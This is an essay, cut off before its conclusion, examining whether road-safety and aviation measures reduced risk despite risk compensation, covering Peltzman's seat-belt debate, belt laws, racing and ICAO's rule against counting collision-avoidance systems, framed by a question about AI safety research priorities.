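# Whether safety fields reduced risk without modelling risk compensation, and what that implies for AI safety research

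## The question, and how risk can fall per use yet rise in total

Risk compensation occurs when a safety improvement leads people to behave more riskily or to use the safer product more. For example, a driver with better brakes follows the car ahead more closely, or a climber with a stronger rope tries a harder route. In a 2000 lecture to injury-prevention specialists, Hedlund described this as people "using up" the added safety. Researchers have argued for decades, mostly about cars, over how much of the safety gain is lost this way.

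The argument reached AI in 2024, in the comments under *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (zac_kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a post on supervising very capable AI systems. One side asked whether most other safety fields had reduced absolute risk while ignoring risk compensation. If so, AI safety researchers need not give the effect much weight when choosing what to work on. The other side accepted this history but denied that it applies to AI. Neither side offered data to support the historical claim.

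The question bundles four claims:

- Risk fell.
- The people doing the safety work did not model compensation.
- Compensation was small.
- AI safety researchers may therefore ignore it.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. Deaths can fall because people give up an activity, even if those who continue become more reckless. People in a field can worry a lot about risk compensation and see little of it, perhaps because the worry led to rules that prevented it. The historical claims could all be true and the last claim, about AI, still be wrong if AI differs from cars in some way that matters. Cars, airlines, anaesthesia, nuclear power, HIV prevention, and nineteenth-century mines and railways all have records long enough to test the historical claims.

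### Exposure times risk per use

Exposure is how much of the risky thing people do: miles they drive, flights they board, operations they perform. Risk per use is the chance of harm per unit of exposure. Absolute risk is the total harm to expect over a period, and it is the product of the two:

total harm = exposure × risk per use

In an invented country, 100 people a year die on the roads. Engineers fit every car with a device that would halve deaths per mile if people drove as before. That 50% is the engineering effect, the fall in harm a measure would bring if nobody changed their behaviour. But drivers feel safer and crash 20% more often per mile. Deaths per mile therefore fall to 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 of the old level, a 40% reduction instead of 50%. The offset share is the part of the engineering effect that changed behaviour cancels, here 10 points out of 50, or 20%. At 100% the measure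 has no net effect on harm, and above 100% it backfires and increases harm.

None of that settles what happens to the total, because people may also drive more.

| Situation | Miles driven (old level = 1) | Deaths per mile (old level = 1) | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the device | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Device, same behaviour | 1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Device, 20% more crashes per mile | 1 | 0.6 | 60 |
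| Same, and miles up by half | 1.5 | 0.6 | 90 |
| Same, and miles doubled | 2 | 0.6 | 120 |

Total deaths fall only if miles grow by a factor of less than 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. Above that break-even point, total deaths rise even though each mile is 40% safer than it was.

The offset share also depends on why people drive more. Suppose they drive 50% more because the device reassures them. Then the extra miles are risk compensation too, and the offset share measured on total deaths is 80%, because the device saves ten lives where the engineers expected fifty. If people instead drive more because they got richer, the device didn't cause the extra deaths, and the offset share stays at 20%. There are 90 deaths in both cases, so the death toll alone isn't enough to determine which one happened.

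(The matching 20%s are a quirk of the halving. If the device had cut deaths per mile by only a tenth, the same 20% rise in crashes would have left them at 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 of the old level, an offset share of 180%. For a given change in behaviour, weak measures are easier to cancel than strong ones.)

When a product becomes safer per use, total risk can still rise because people use it more, even if they use it no more dangerously. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) describes a hypothetical cigarette that is half as deadly as an ordinary one. Smokers respond by smoking twice as many, so each smoker's risk is the same as before. Fewer people then quit and more start, so total deaths from smoking rise.

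For a single catastrophe, absolute risk means the total probability that it happens, and multiplying the risk per use by the number of uses only approximates it. If a firm makes ten launches, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, the total chance is about 9.6%. If a safeguard halves the chance per launch and the firm responds by making 25 launches, the total rises to about 11.8%.

### What the offset share looks like in practice

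Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, expressed the same idea as an equation in which the actual change in safety equals (1 + *f*) times the engineering change, where *f* represents how road users respond. The offset share is −*f*. He then sorted the traffic studies of his day by their implied values of *f*, which ranged from well below zero to above zero.

Steel beams inside car doors sit at about zero offset, since most drivers do not know the beams are there. An experiment on acceleration found a large partial offset. Drivers sat in a stationary car at a junction and chose the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming one, sometimes with full engine power and sometimes with the power restricted. Full power gave them an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin. They accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three quarters of it. (That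 is a share of the margin in seconds; nobody crashed, so it does not convert directly into deaths.)

Painted pedestrian crossings are Evans's clearest example of a safety measure backfiring. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. Much of the gap arose because more people used the painted crossings, but these still had about twice as many casualties per pedestrian. Evans thought the paint made pedestrians feel safer than drivers' behavior justified. Because the comparison is between different places, some of the difference might come from where cities choose to paint crossings, though a twofold difference is a lot to attribute to that.

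The offset share can also be negative, when a safety measure reminds people of danger and they take more care. Many researchers therefore prefer the broader term "behavioural adaptation", which *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) defines as every change of behaviour that a safety measure triggers, good or bad. Evans also objected that "risk compensation" names a cause before anyone has established one, but it is still the usual term for harmful adaptation.

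### Risk homeostasis

The psychologist Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, argued that the offset share is always about 100% in the long run, because a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk its people are willing to accept. He compared this to a thermostat. If you open a window, the heating works harder until the room is back at the set temperature. Similarly, if a road is made safer, drivers speed up until they feel as much risk as before. On this view, engineering cannot lastingly reduce accidents per hour on the road, and only a change in how much risk people accept can.

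This is a much stronger claim than risk compensation. Vrolix contrasts it with the theory of the economist Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 study of American car standards made the subject famous. Peltzman leaves the size of the offset open, whereas Wilde holds that it is virtually complete. If Wilde is right, the history that both sides accepted in 2024 is almost impossible, unless each field happened to change how much risk its public was willing to take.

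His favourite evidence is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths dropped sharply at first, then returned to trend as people found the roads less dangerous than they had feared. This looks like drivers responding to perceived danger. But the switch was not a real and lasting safety improvement, so it is weak evidence on whether drivers would cancel out all of one. Hoyes, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, also reported that people overcompensated on particular behaviours in simulated driving, but this is limited support because a simulated crash hurts nobody.

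The long-run record is harder for Wilde to explain. Evans points out that American traffic deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, and that no plausible conversion from miles to hours would remove that gap. Wilde preferred to measure deaths per head of population. O'Neill and Williams (1998), in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, repeat his figures, in which deaths per kilometre fell about ninefold between 1927 and 1987 while deaths per head showed no trend. Distance travelled per head must therefore have risen about ninefold too. But suburbs and rising wages gave people other reasons to buy cars and drive further, and a flat rate produced that way is not evidence that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk constant. The rate did not stay flat either, since by O'Neill and Williams's count American deaths per head fell 26% from 1966 to 1987 and another 18% after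 that.

They also ask how the thermostat could work. No driver knows the national death rate from month to month, let alone adjusts his speed to restore it. Wilde's defenders can always reply that the public's target must have changed, but Vrolix reports that the theory gives no way to measure the target. Any fall in deaths can therefore count as a fall in the target, and no accident statistics could ever prove the theory wrong.

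Risk homeostasis is a poor guide, but rejecting it doesn't rule out ordinary risk compensation. Even O'Neill and Williams, who are among the harshest critics, accept that drivers may go faster when they can feel an improvement, such as better brakes or headlights.

### Who compensates

Nearly all the evidence so far is about users (drivers and pedestrians), but organisations can compensate too. Firms that operate a dangerous technology can run it harder, as when a haulier with safer lorries sets tighter schedules. Designers can change what they build, as when a carmaker pairs better brakes with a bigger engine, and regulators can change what they allow, as when a government raises the speed limit because cars have improved. The worried side in 2024 had this compensation by organisations in mind.

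Small offsets among users are weak evidence about how organisations will respond. Evans found no case in which road users measurably responded to a safety change they could not see. This is reassuring about drivers, but the carmaker knows exactly which beams are in the door and could respond by making the rest of the frame lighter.

Crowding out is a related effect in which safety work by one party leads another to do less. Suppose a council installs crash barriers, and a carmaker therefore shelves its plans for stronger doors. Nobody drives any faster, but the barriers still improve safety less than the council expected.

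### Not modelling it and not having it

"Did not think about compensation" can mean several things, because attention to compensation comes in four degrees: none, informal awareness, measurement after the decision, and a rule or model that people use when they make the decision.

Some writers on road safety recognised risk compensation early, though only informally. Evans quotes two psychologists, Gibson and Crooks, who wrote in 1938 that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers soon learn the new stopping distance and keep the same relative margin. He also quotes Smeed, who in 1949 responded to the complaint that better roads merely let motorists go faster. Smeed expected some such effect nearly every time, but saw no reason why it should exactly cancel the gain, and advised choosing whichever measures led to fewer accidents. Neither passage includes an estimate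 of the effect's size.

Measurement came later. Vrolix describes a study, requested by Parliament, of Britain's 1983 seat-belt law. It looked at deaths among pedestrians and cyclists as well as drivers. In September 1987 an international expert group began the review that became the OECD's *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System*.

An example of the fourth degree is a target level of safety, a maximum accident rate, fixed by a rule, that a system must be shown to meet before officials approve a change. It differs from Wilde's similarly named "target level of risk", which is the amount of risk people supposedly want. Such a rule can limit compensation even if nobody predicts it, as long as the calculation includes the extra traffic or closer spacing that the improvement will make possible.

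Risk compensation may have been common even in a field that had no model of it, since drivers can speed up whether or not researchers have modelled that response. Leaving compensation out makes the forecast too optimistic. Engineers might promise a 50% reduction in risk and get 40%, and perhaps nobody would find out why.

A field can also deal with compensation quite well without modelling it. Unlike an estimate from a crash-test dummy, a count of deaths before and after a law includes the effects of behaviour, even if the people counting have never heard of risk compensation. A ministry can keep the measures after which deaths fell and drop the others, which is more or less what Smeed recommended, and this will tend to remove the ones that backfire. Evans thought the size of the response, *f*, could only be learned from data after the measure is in place, and usually with great difficulty.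 This approach works for roads because crashes are frequent and each one adds little to the total harm, so a ministry can get a measure wrong, see it in the figures and try something else.

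## Cars: seat belts, safety standards and racing

Rohin Shah, who took the less worried side in the 2024 exchange, guessed that nobody thought much about risk compensation when seat belts came in. This looks about right for the American car standards of the 1960s but is wrong for Britain's seat belt law, because every MP received a letter about risk compensation before the 1981 vote. In both countries, most of the evidence is against the idea that drivers cancelled the whole safety gain by taking more risks, but researchers still disagree about whether they cancelled part of it.

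American roads have become much safer per mile, though total deaths have fallen less. Deaths fell from 3.4 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1975 to 1.1 in 2010, a drop of about two thirds. But Americans were driving 125% more miles by then, so total deaths fell by only about a quarter, to roughly 33,000 a year. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, the economists Maheshri and Winston (2026) put the average fall in the death rate at 3% a year from 1920 to 2010. The rate has not improved since, and it has risen slightly since COVID began in 2020. By their figures, total deaths were only about 2% lower in 2023 than in 2000. These totals can't show how much of the extra driving was risk compensation.

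### What American engineers left out

In the mid to late 1960s the US federal government required carmakers to fit certain safety features. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that deaths would be about 20% higher without these devices. The studies assumed that driving behaviour would stay the same, so their estimates did not account for risk compensation.

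Risk compensation was known informally before the United States adopted its car safety standards, and Smeed had discussed it in print in 1949. The economists Lave and Weber used it to argue against safety regulation in 1970, when the standards were already in force. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, began evaluating the effectiveness of the required technologies in 1975, roughly a decade after the decision to require them. By 2014 its analysts had evaluated nearly every life-saving device introduced since about 1960.

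### Peltzman's calculation

Peltzman argued for a complete offset in 1975, in a journal article and a longer study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975). He began with the engineers' estimate that deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, which implies that the devices should have cut deaths by about 17% (from 1.2 to 1).

Peltzman then considered how drivers would respond. Drivers want to arrive both soon and unhurt, but driving faster makes injury more likely. A padded dashboard makes a crash less harmful, so a driver weighing speed against safety might drive a little faster or less attentively. Peltzman called this more "intense" driving.

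His theory doesn't predict the size of drivers' response, so to measure it he had to estimate how many people would have died without regulation. He fitted an equation to death rates from before the standards, using factors such as income, the cost of an accident and the number of young drivers, and used it to forecast deaths in the regulated years. Effective standards should have kept actual deaths well below this forecast, but they were close to it. In the passage that the Fraser Institute quotes, he was most confident that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

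That is an offset share of about 100%. However, Peltzman did not observe driving here, and his method attributes any error in the equation to driver behaviour. If a factor missing from the equation raised deaths after 1966, the standards would look useless even if everybody drove as before.

Peltzman therefore also looked at who died. Padding protects people in the car but not pedestrians. If drivers respond by crashing more, more pedestrians and motorcyclists should die, offsetting some of the fall in occupants' deaths. The table shows a hypothetical case with round numbers close to American totals in the 1980s and 1990s. In it, the devices cut occupants' deaths per crash by 20%, and the last row shows how much more often people must crash to cancel the whole gain.

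| Situation | Crashes (old level = 1) | Occupant deaths | Other deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No devices | 1 | 35,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Devices, same driving | 1 | 28,000 | 5,000 | 33,000 |
| Devices, complete offset | 1.21 | 33,900 | 6,100 | 40,000 |

A complete offset therefore requires about a fifth more crashes and a fifth more deaths outside the car, which should be easy to detect. Peltzman reported this kind of pattern, with fewer occupant deaths, more deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists, and more non-fatal accidents.

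Risk compensation seems unlikely to have offset the benefits of this equipment, though, because crashes would have had to rise a great deal in response to devices that people mostly did not notice or did not use. Drivers can't feel an energy-absorbing steering column, and most of them ignored the belts. Maheshri and Winston put American belt use at only 19% even in 1985.

### The reanalyses

Other researchers rechecked the calculation within a year. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976) contains Joksch's objections and Peltzman's reply. Joksch rebuilt the equations and found them unstable, which makes them useless for forecasting what would have happened without regulation. He thought Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily, omitted important ones, and used some that were correlated with each other. When two causes rise together, their effects are hard to separate,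 and small changes can shift the forecasts a lot. Peltzman's cross-sectional analysis, which compares places instead of years, also conflicted with his time series on important factors. Joksch then built a mock "model" of pedestrian deaths to show how easily one can misuse a trend.

In *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, Robertson (1977) rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data, and presented evidence that Peltzman had not considered. In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981), he used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 to compare deaths per mile, controlling for vehicle type and age. He estimated that the safety standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years.

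Robertson also found somewhat fewer fatal collisions between the regulated cars and pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, the opposite of the shift that Peltzman predicted. Dual brakes may have prevented some of these collisions and hidden a small amount of riskier driving, but the finding is still difficult to reconcile with a one-fifth increase in deaths outside the car.

Economists who redid the statistics in the 1980s mostly reached conclusions between Peltzman's and Robertson's, but closer to Robertson's. *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* (Graham and Garber, 1984) showed that reasonable changes to Peltzman's model changed its result, and estimated that the standards saved tens of thousands of lives in the 1970s. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) made new time-series estimates and found some compensation, but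 the engineering effect seemed much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) applied Peltzman's basic model to a richer data set and found almost no offset.

Peltzman has since conceded that the method was weak. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he called the paper "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to do it again. He stands by the theory, and points out that his critics mostly dispute the size of the response (the offset share), not whether there is one. The claim that the offset share is 100% has not held up well.

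### Britain's belt law

British ministers were fairly open about how they forecast the benefits of seat belts. In 1977 an MP asked for the evidence that belts would have saved 1,000 people a year. The answer in Hansard (1977), the official record of Parliament, used two inputs: how well belts prevent injury, and how many of the people hurt had a belt available but weren't wearing it. Neither input allows for a change in driving. In Hansard (1980), the transport minister's projections varied only with how many people wore belts. Belts would save 1,000 lives and prevent 10,000 serious injuries a year if everyone wore them, 650 lives if 75% did, and 300 if 50% did.

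The British forecasts also left out compensation, although it was part of the debate. John Adams, a geographer at University College London, had compared countries with and without belt laws and concluded that the laws did not reduce deaths, perhaps because belts made drivers careless. On 7 July 1981 the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, which wanted the law, wrote to all MPs about his paper. In the letter, which Adams (2009) reprints in *Seat belts*, the society summarised his argument about "a sense of false security", said that his paper needed detailed analysis, and called the thesis unproven for the time being.

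The Department of Transport had already done some of that analysis. It asked J. E. Isles, a member of its staff, to critique Adams's work. According to Adams, in *Seat belt legislation and the Isles Report*, Isles looked at eight European countries with belt laws and concluded in April 1981 that the laws had produced no detectable change in road deaths. The department did not publish the report before the vote. Adams, who is not a neutral source, says the department suppressed it. On his account, officials considered the objection and went ahead despite an unwelcome finding.

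*The Efficacy of Seat Belt Legislation* (Adams, 1982) covered countries with over 80% of the world's cars. After the 1973 oil crisis, road deaths fell more in the countries without belt laws than in those with them. But the crisis changed how much and how fast people drove, and there is no reason to think it did so equally everywhere. Data this noisy could easily hide the effect of a belt law that cut deaths by several per cent, so the lack of a detectable change is weak evidence that the laws had no effect.

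After the vote, an MP asked for another study of foreign experience. The minister declined, saying he would rather spend the money on monitoring seat belts in Britain (Hansard, 1981). The department then did so. In March 1985 a minister described plans for an analysis by the government's road laboratory, injury studies in hospitals and universities, and work by James Durbin and Andrew Harvey, two statisticians from the London School of Economics (Hansard, 1985).

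Durbin and Harvey looked for the shift Peltzman had predicted. Commercial Motor's *Trial Goes Full Circle* reports that they found a 23% fall in the number of car drivers killed or seriously injured and a 20% fall among van drivers. The number rose by 3% among rear-seat passengers, whom the law did not cover, and by 5% among cyclists, and it fell by 0.5% among pedestrians. None of these last three changes was statistically significant.

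The result for deaths alone was less reassuring. The economists Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, list Durbin and Harvey's study among those that found a significant increase in deaths outside the car. But if belted drivers had become more reckless, they should have injured more pedestrians as well as killed more. Serious injuries are far more common than deaths, so an increase in injuries should have been easier to detect. The rise in deaths is puzzling, but on its own it isn't convincing evidence of risk compensation. In December 1985 the minister told MPs that Durbin and Harvey's further work had confirmed the main report (Hansard, 1985).

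The official estimate of lives saved shrank a lot. Adams, in *Myth Inflation*, cites an October 1985 press release in which the department claimed 200 lives a year, fewer than the minister had projected if only half of people wore belts. Compensation could explain part of the shortfall, but so could an optimistic estimate of what belts do, or a law that mainly persuaded careful drivers to wear them. The royal society later claimed that the law had saved 60,000 lives in 25 years. That is 2,400 a year, more than twice the most that ministers had projected if everyone complied, and is probably far too high.

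### Watching how people drive

Death totals are indirect evidence of whether seat belts make people drive recklessly, but researchers can also observe drivers from the roadside. Lund and Zador (1984), in *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, did this in Newfoundland before and after the province made belts compulsory. Belt use there rose from 16% of drivers to 77%. They did the same in Nova Scotia, which had no such law and where belt use did not change.

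Lund and Zador measured speed, the distance to the car in front, the gaps people accepted when turning across traffic, and what drivers did at an amber light. Newfoundland drivers changed in much the same way as Nova Scotians, except that they became slower relative to Nova Scotians on four-lane expressways. Lund and Zador concluded that risk compensation had no merit as an explanation of what happens after belt laws. Four behaviours in one province can't support so strong a conclusion, but the results are good evidence against a large compensating response, since most of the new wearers had buckled up because of the law and not because they were about to drive somewhere dangerous.

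Evans reached a similar view in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, citing a test-track study in which drivers showed no systematic change in speed when they switched between wearing and not wearing belts. He estimated that riskier driving offset between 10% and minus 20% of the safety benefit of belts, so if anything belts made people slightly more careful. He also thought the prospect of a $20 fine does more to control speed than the risk of dying. If this is right, traffic policing limits risk compensation even though that isn't its purpose.

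American seat belt laws allowed a bigger test. New York passed the first in December 1984, and by 1997 every other state except New Hampshire had followed, at different times. Cohen and Einav's 2003 study covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. It uses the differences in timing to compare states that had just passed a law with states that had not, while controlling for lasting differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year.

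Cohen and Einav also had data on how many people wore belts. People are more likely to buckle up when they expect danger, such as bad weather, so a simple comparison finds more belt use where there are more deaths and makes belts look harmful. Several earlier studies had found this pattern, including some by Garbacz, who had found little or no offset in 1985. Cohen and Einav avoided the problem by using only the changes in belt use that came from the laws. A law raised use by about 11 percentage points if police could fine people only after stopping them for something else, and by about 22 points if police could stop them just for not wearing a belt.

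Each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not change significantly. When Cohen and Einav repeated some of the earlier analyses with this correction, the apparent harm to these groups disappeared. They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the government's figure of 5,536.

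*The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (Traynor, 1993) found more evidence of risk compensation. Traynor examined individual accident reports and concluded that people drove more aggressively and less attentively as conditions became safer. But accident reports cover only people who crashed, and a safer environment changes which drivers crash.

Anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking under hard braking so that the driver can still steer, did much worse than seat belts. One German researcher predicted that fitting them to every car in the country would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. Researchers in Munich then randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without them. According to Evans, some types of crash became less common and others more common, with no overall change. Drivers with the new brakes seem to have taken less care on snow and ice.

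The offset was about 100% when measured in crashes. But the extra crashes were milder than the ones the brakes prevented, so Evans thought total harm had still fallen, though by less than expected. The random assignment matters because German insurers also found that cars with anti-lock brakes crashed more, which could mean that riskier drivers had bought them. Taxi drivers earn money by getting places quickly, so they may respond more to the brakes than commuters would.

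Swedish drivers with studded winter tyres behaved similarly. They took a curve faster than drivers with ordinary tyres, but not fast enough to use up all the extra grip. Drivers can feel the effect of better brakes and tyres while driving, whereas a seat belt does nothing until the car hits something.

### How much do belts really save?

Maheshri and Winston argue that most of this field has measured the wrong thing. The chance of dying on the road is the chance of a crash multiplied by the chance of dying in that crash, and crash tests and police reports give only the second number. If belts make people crash more often, studies based on these sources cannot detect it, however careful the researchers are. Comparing a belted driver with an unbelted passenger in the same car doesn't help, because both were in a car that crashed.

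Studies based on crash tests or crash reports find that belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of whole populations, such as Cohen and Einav's, find something like 10%. Maheshri and Winston think the difference is mostly bias in the first group, because those studies ignore compensation and because careful drivers are more likely to wear belts. As a check, they point out that American belt use rose from about 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023 while deaths fell by only 2%.

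The general criticism is sound, but the comparison overstates the gap. The 40 to 60% is how much a belt helps the person wearing it. The 10% is roughly how much deaths in the whole population change when belt use changes, which should be smaller even if nobody compensates. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45% and driving stays the same, raising belt use from 70% to 92% should reduce occupant deaths by about 14%. The 2% should be compared with this 14%, and it is also a raw total that includes pedestrians and the effect of any growth in miles driven.

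Cohen and Einav's estimates, converted in the same way, imply that a belt cuts the wearer's risk by between a sixth and a third, depending on which of their equations is used, which is still less than 45%. For compensation to explain all of that difference, belt wearers would have to crash about 20 to 50% more often, and many more pedestrians would be dying. It is more likely that much of the difference arises because cautious people obey belt laws first, and they had less to gain from wearing belts.

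Maheshri and Winston have better evidence that drivers compensate for other devices. In a 2006 study with a colleague, they found that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and anti-lock brakes. They are more optimistic about driver-assistance systems. Carmakers introduced these systems at different times in otherwise identical versions of the same model, and a recent study that used this staggered timing found that they reduced accidents and deaths.

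### Racing

Racing drivers have much more to gain than commuters from trading a safety margin for speed, because a slightly faster lap can win the race. They also accept far more danger. By Evans's figures, drivers in the Indianapolis 500 died at 1,400 times the ordinary rate per mile. He doubted that the two groups share the same psychology, so racing is weak evidence about commuters. It is more useful as evidence about what happens when people compete.

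Sobel and Nesbit found in 2007 that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. Pope and Tollison studied the NASCAR rule that made drivers wear a head-and-neck restraint. In a passage of their 2010 paper quoted by the Fraser Institute, they report that the restraint "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury" and that accidents per race went up.

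The drivers compensated but were still much safer. If a restraint prevents nine in ten serious injuries per crash, drivers would have to crash ten times as often to cancel the benefit, and crashes would put them out of the race long before they reached that rate. Compensation offset only a small share of the reduction in drivers' injuries, though the extra crashes still wreck cars and can hurt people who aren't wearing the restraint.

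Formula One gives the worst result for safety engineers. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* covers the seasons from 1963 to 1973 and estimates that safety changes, on average, left the number of driver casualties unchanged. The drivers' response was larger when the analysis was limited to the chance of dying in a given crash. Ordinary drivers seem to ignore reductions in that chance, at least those from seat belts. Formula One drivers of that period had good reason to think about it, since they could expect to see colleagues killed.

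Riskier driving did not keep fully offsetting the safety improvements in racing. No Formula One driver had a fatal crash at a grand prix between Ayrton Senna's in 1994 and Jules Bianchi's in 2014. NASCAR's top series went at least two decades without a driver's death after Dale Earnhardt died in February 2001. Drivers were still trying to win, so the most likely explanation is that their crashes had become much easier to survive.

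## Airlines: fewer deaths per flight and rules on using the gain

Airline passengers can't use up a safety gain the way a racing driver can by driving a better car harder, though they can fly more often. Those best placed to use it up are the authorities that decide how closely aircraft may fly, the airlines that choose routes and aircraft, and the pilots. Total deaths have fallen a long way, but aviation is a poor example of a field that ignored risk compensation, because international rules forbid one form of it.

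### Deaths per boarding and in total

In 2024 Arnold Barnett, who studies air safety at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra estimated the risk of death per passenger boarding on commercial flights worldwide. The table shows their estimates for each period, from MIT News' *Study*, and the improvement since the first period.

| Period | Boardings per death | Times safer than in 1968–1977 |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | 1 |
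| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 3.7 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 7.7 |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 23 |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 39 |

Total deaths would have risen only if boardings had grown more than 39-fold, and they grew much less than that. Airlines carried very roughly 400 million passengers a year in the early 1970s and a little over 3 billion in 2018–2022, a period that includes the pandemic. Multiplying these numbers by the death rates per boarding gives about 1,100 deaths a year in the first period and 230 in the last. Both figures are estimates, but the fall is too large for errors in the passenger numbers to explain.

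The same figures limit how much of the gain extra flying could have cancelled. If passenger numbers had stayed at 400 million, the lower rate would have meant about 30 deaths a year. The extra flying therefore added about 200 deaths a year, against a possible saving of about 1,070. Even if people flew more only because flying had become safer, this would have cancelled a bit under 20% of the gain. The true figure is probably far lower, since fares fell and incomes rose. This limit doesn't cover riskier behaviour by pilots or airlines, because the death rate already includes its effects.

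(The series also leaves out Covid-19 caught on board. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that this led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide from March 2020 through December 2022, far more than crashes did. Most of the American victims were not passengers, but people whom passengers later infected.)

The average combines countries with very different death rates. In the two safer of the study's three groups of countries, about one passenger died per 80 million boardings in 2018–2022. The third group's rate had also roughly halved, but it was still 36.5 times the safest group's.

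In January 2025 a passenger plane and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing more than 60 people. At one death per 80 million boardings, we would expect 60 deaths in 4.8 billion boardings, or about five years of American traffic. *An ‘aerial version of Moore’s Law’ has dramatically improved safety* (Ma, 2025) quotes the aviation scientist Anthony Brickhouse, who said he wasn't shocked by the collision because there had been several close calls around American airports in the previous two to three years. In June an Air India airliner crashed after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board. One or two crashes now account for most of the deaths in a typical year, so a single bad year is weak evidence that the trend has ended.

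Barnett attributes the long improvement in safety to better technology, extensive training, and the work of bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. Investigators find out why an aircraft crashed, and regulators and airlines then change equipment or training across whole fleets. Ground-proximity warnings, for example, alert pilots who are about to fly into terrain. These warnings leave little room for risk compensation, because an airline gains nothing by flying closer to terrain.

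### How aircraft stay apart

Airlines and air traffic authorities gain when aircraft fly closer together, because more aircraft then fit into the same airspace. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for international flight, includes both preventing collisions and speeding up the flow of traffic in its definition of air traffic control (*Annex 11*, 2013). The people responsible for keeping aircraft apart therefore also have a reason to bring them closer together.

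Controllers keep aircraft at least a fixed distance apart, vertically or horizontally. Before an authority reduces one of these distances, it has to show that the risk of collision will stay below the target level of safety, which for vertical spacing at cruising height is usually 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. Analysts estimate how often aircraft will stray from their assigned heights and how often another aircraft will be in the way. Denser traffic makes the second more likely, so the estimate has to include the extra aircraft that the change will attract. But the target is a rate, so the expected number of accidents can still grow with flying hours.

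The airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) is a backup for when this spacing fails. Airlines buy equipment called TCAS, and people often use the two names interchangeably. It sends radio signals and uses the replies from transponders on nearby aircraft to calculate how soon each aircraft will be at its closest, and whether the two will be at nearly the same height. According to the training guidance in ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), pilots first get a traffic alert 15 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. If the danger persists, they get an instruction such as "climb" or "descend" 15 to 35 seconds before it. When both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

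The United States required ACAS on aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats by the end of 1993. ICAO made it compulsory worldwide for large aircraft from 2003 and for many smaller ones from 2005. *ACAS II Post-implementation Safety Case* (2011), from EUROCONTROL, the agency that coordinates European air traffic, calculates that ACAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about five. The reduction has to be calculated because mid-air collisions are too rare to measure it directly.

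ACAS works only if pilots obey it. In January 2001 two airliners nearly collided over Japan, and in July 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany, killing 71 people. All four aircraft had ACAS, but in both cases one crew followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with it. ICAO's training guidance since 1997 had been to follow ACAS in such a conflict, but this did not become an international requirement until 2003.

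### The rule against counting ACAS

Suppose collisions in some airspace occur exactly at the target rate, and ACAS then cuts the risk to a fifth. If planners are allowed to count ACAS towards meeting the target, they can move aircraft closer together until the risk is back at the target.

| Situation | Collisions per billion hours, ignoring ACAS | Actual collisions per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
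| No ACAS | 5 | 5 |
| ACAS, same spacing | 5 | 1 |
| ACAS, closer spacing because planners count it | 25 | 5 |

The offset share in the last row is 100%, as in Wilde's thermostat, but here an organisation makes the adjustment. Unlike drivers, an air traffic authority has a written target and staff who calculate the risk, so it could cancel an entire safety gain without anybody becoming more reckless.

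ICAO's rules prevent this. *ACAS safety studies* (Carpenter, 2004) quotes three amendments that followed a decision in November 1989. Under the first, the presence of ACAS must not affect whether an area needs air traffic services. The second requires controllers to treat aircraft with and without ACAS the same way, and to ignore the system when they set separation. Under the third, planners must not let ACAS influence the level of service they provide.

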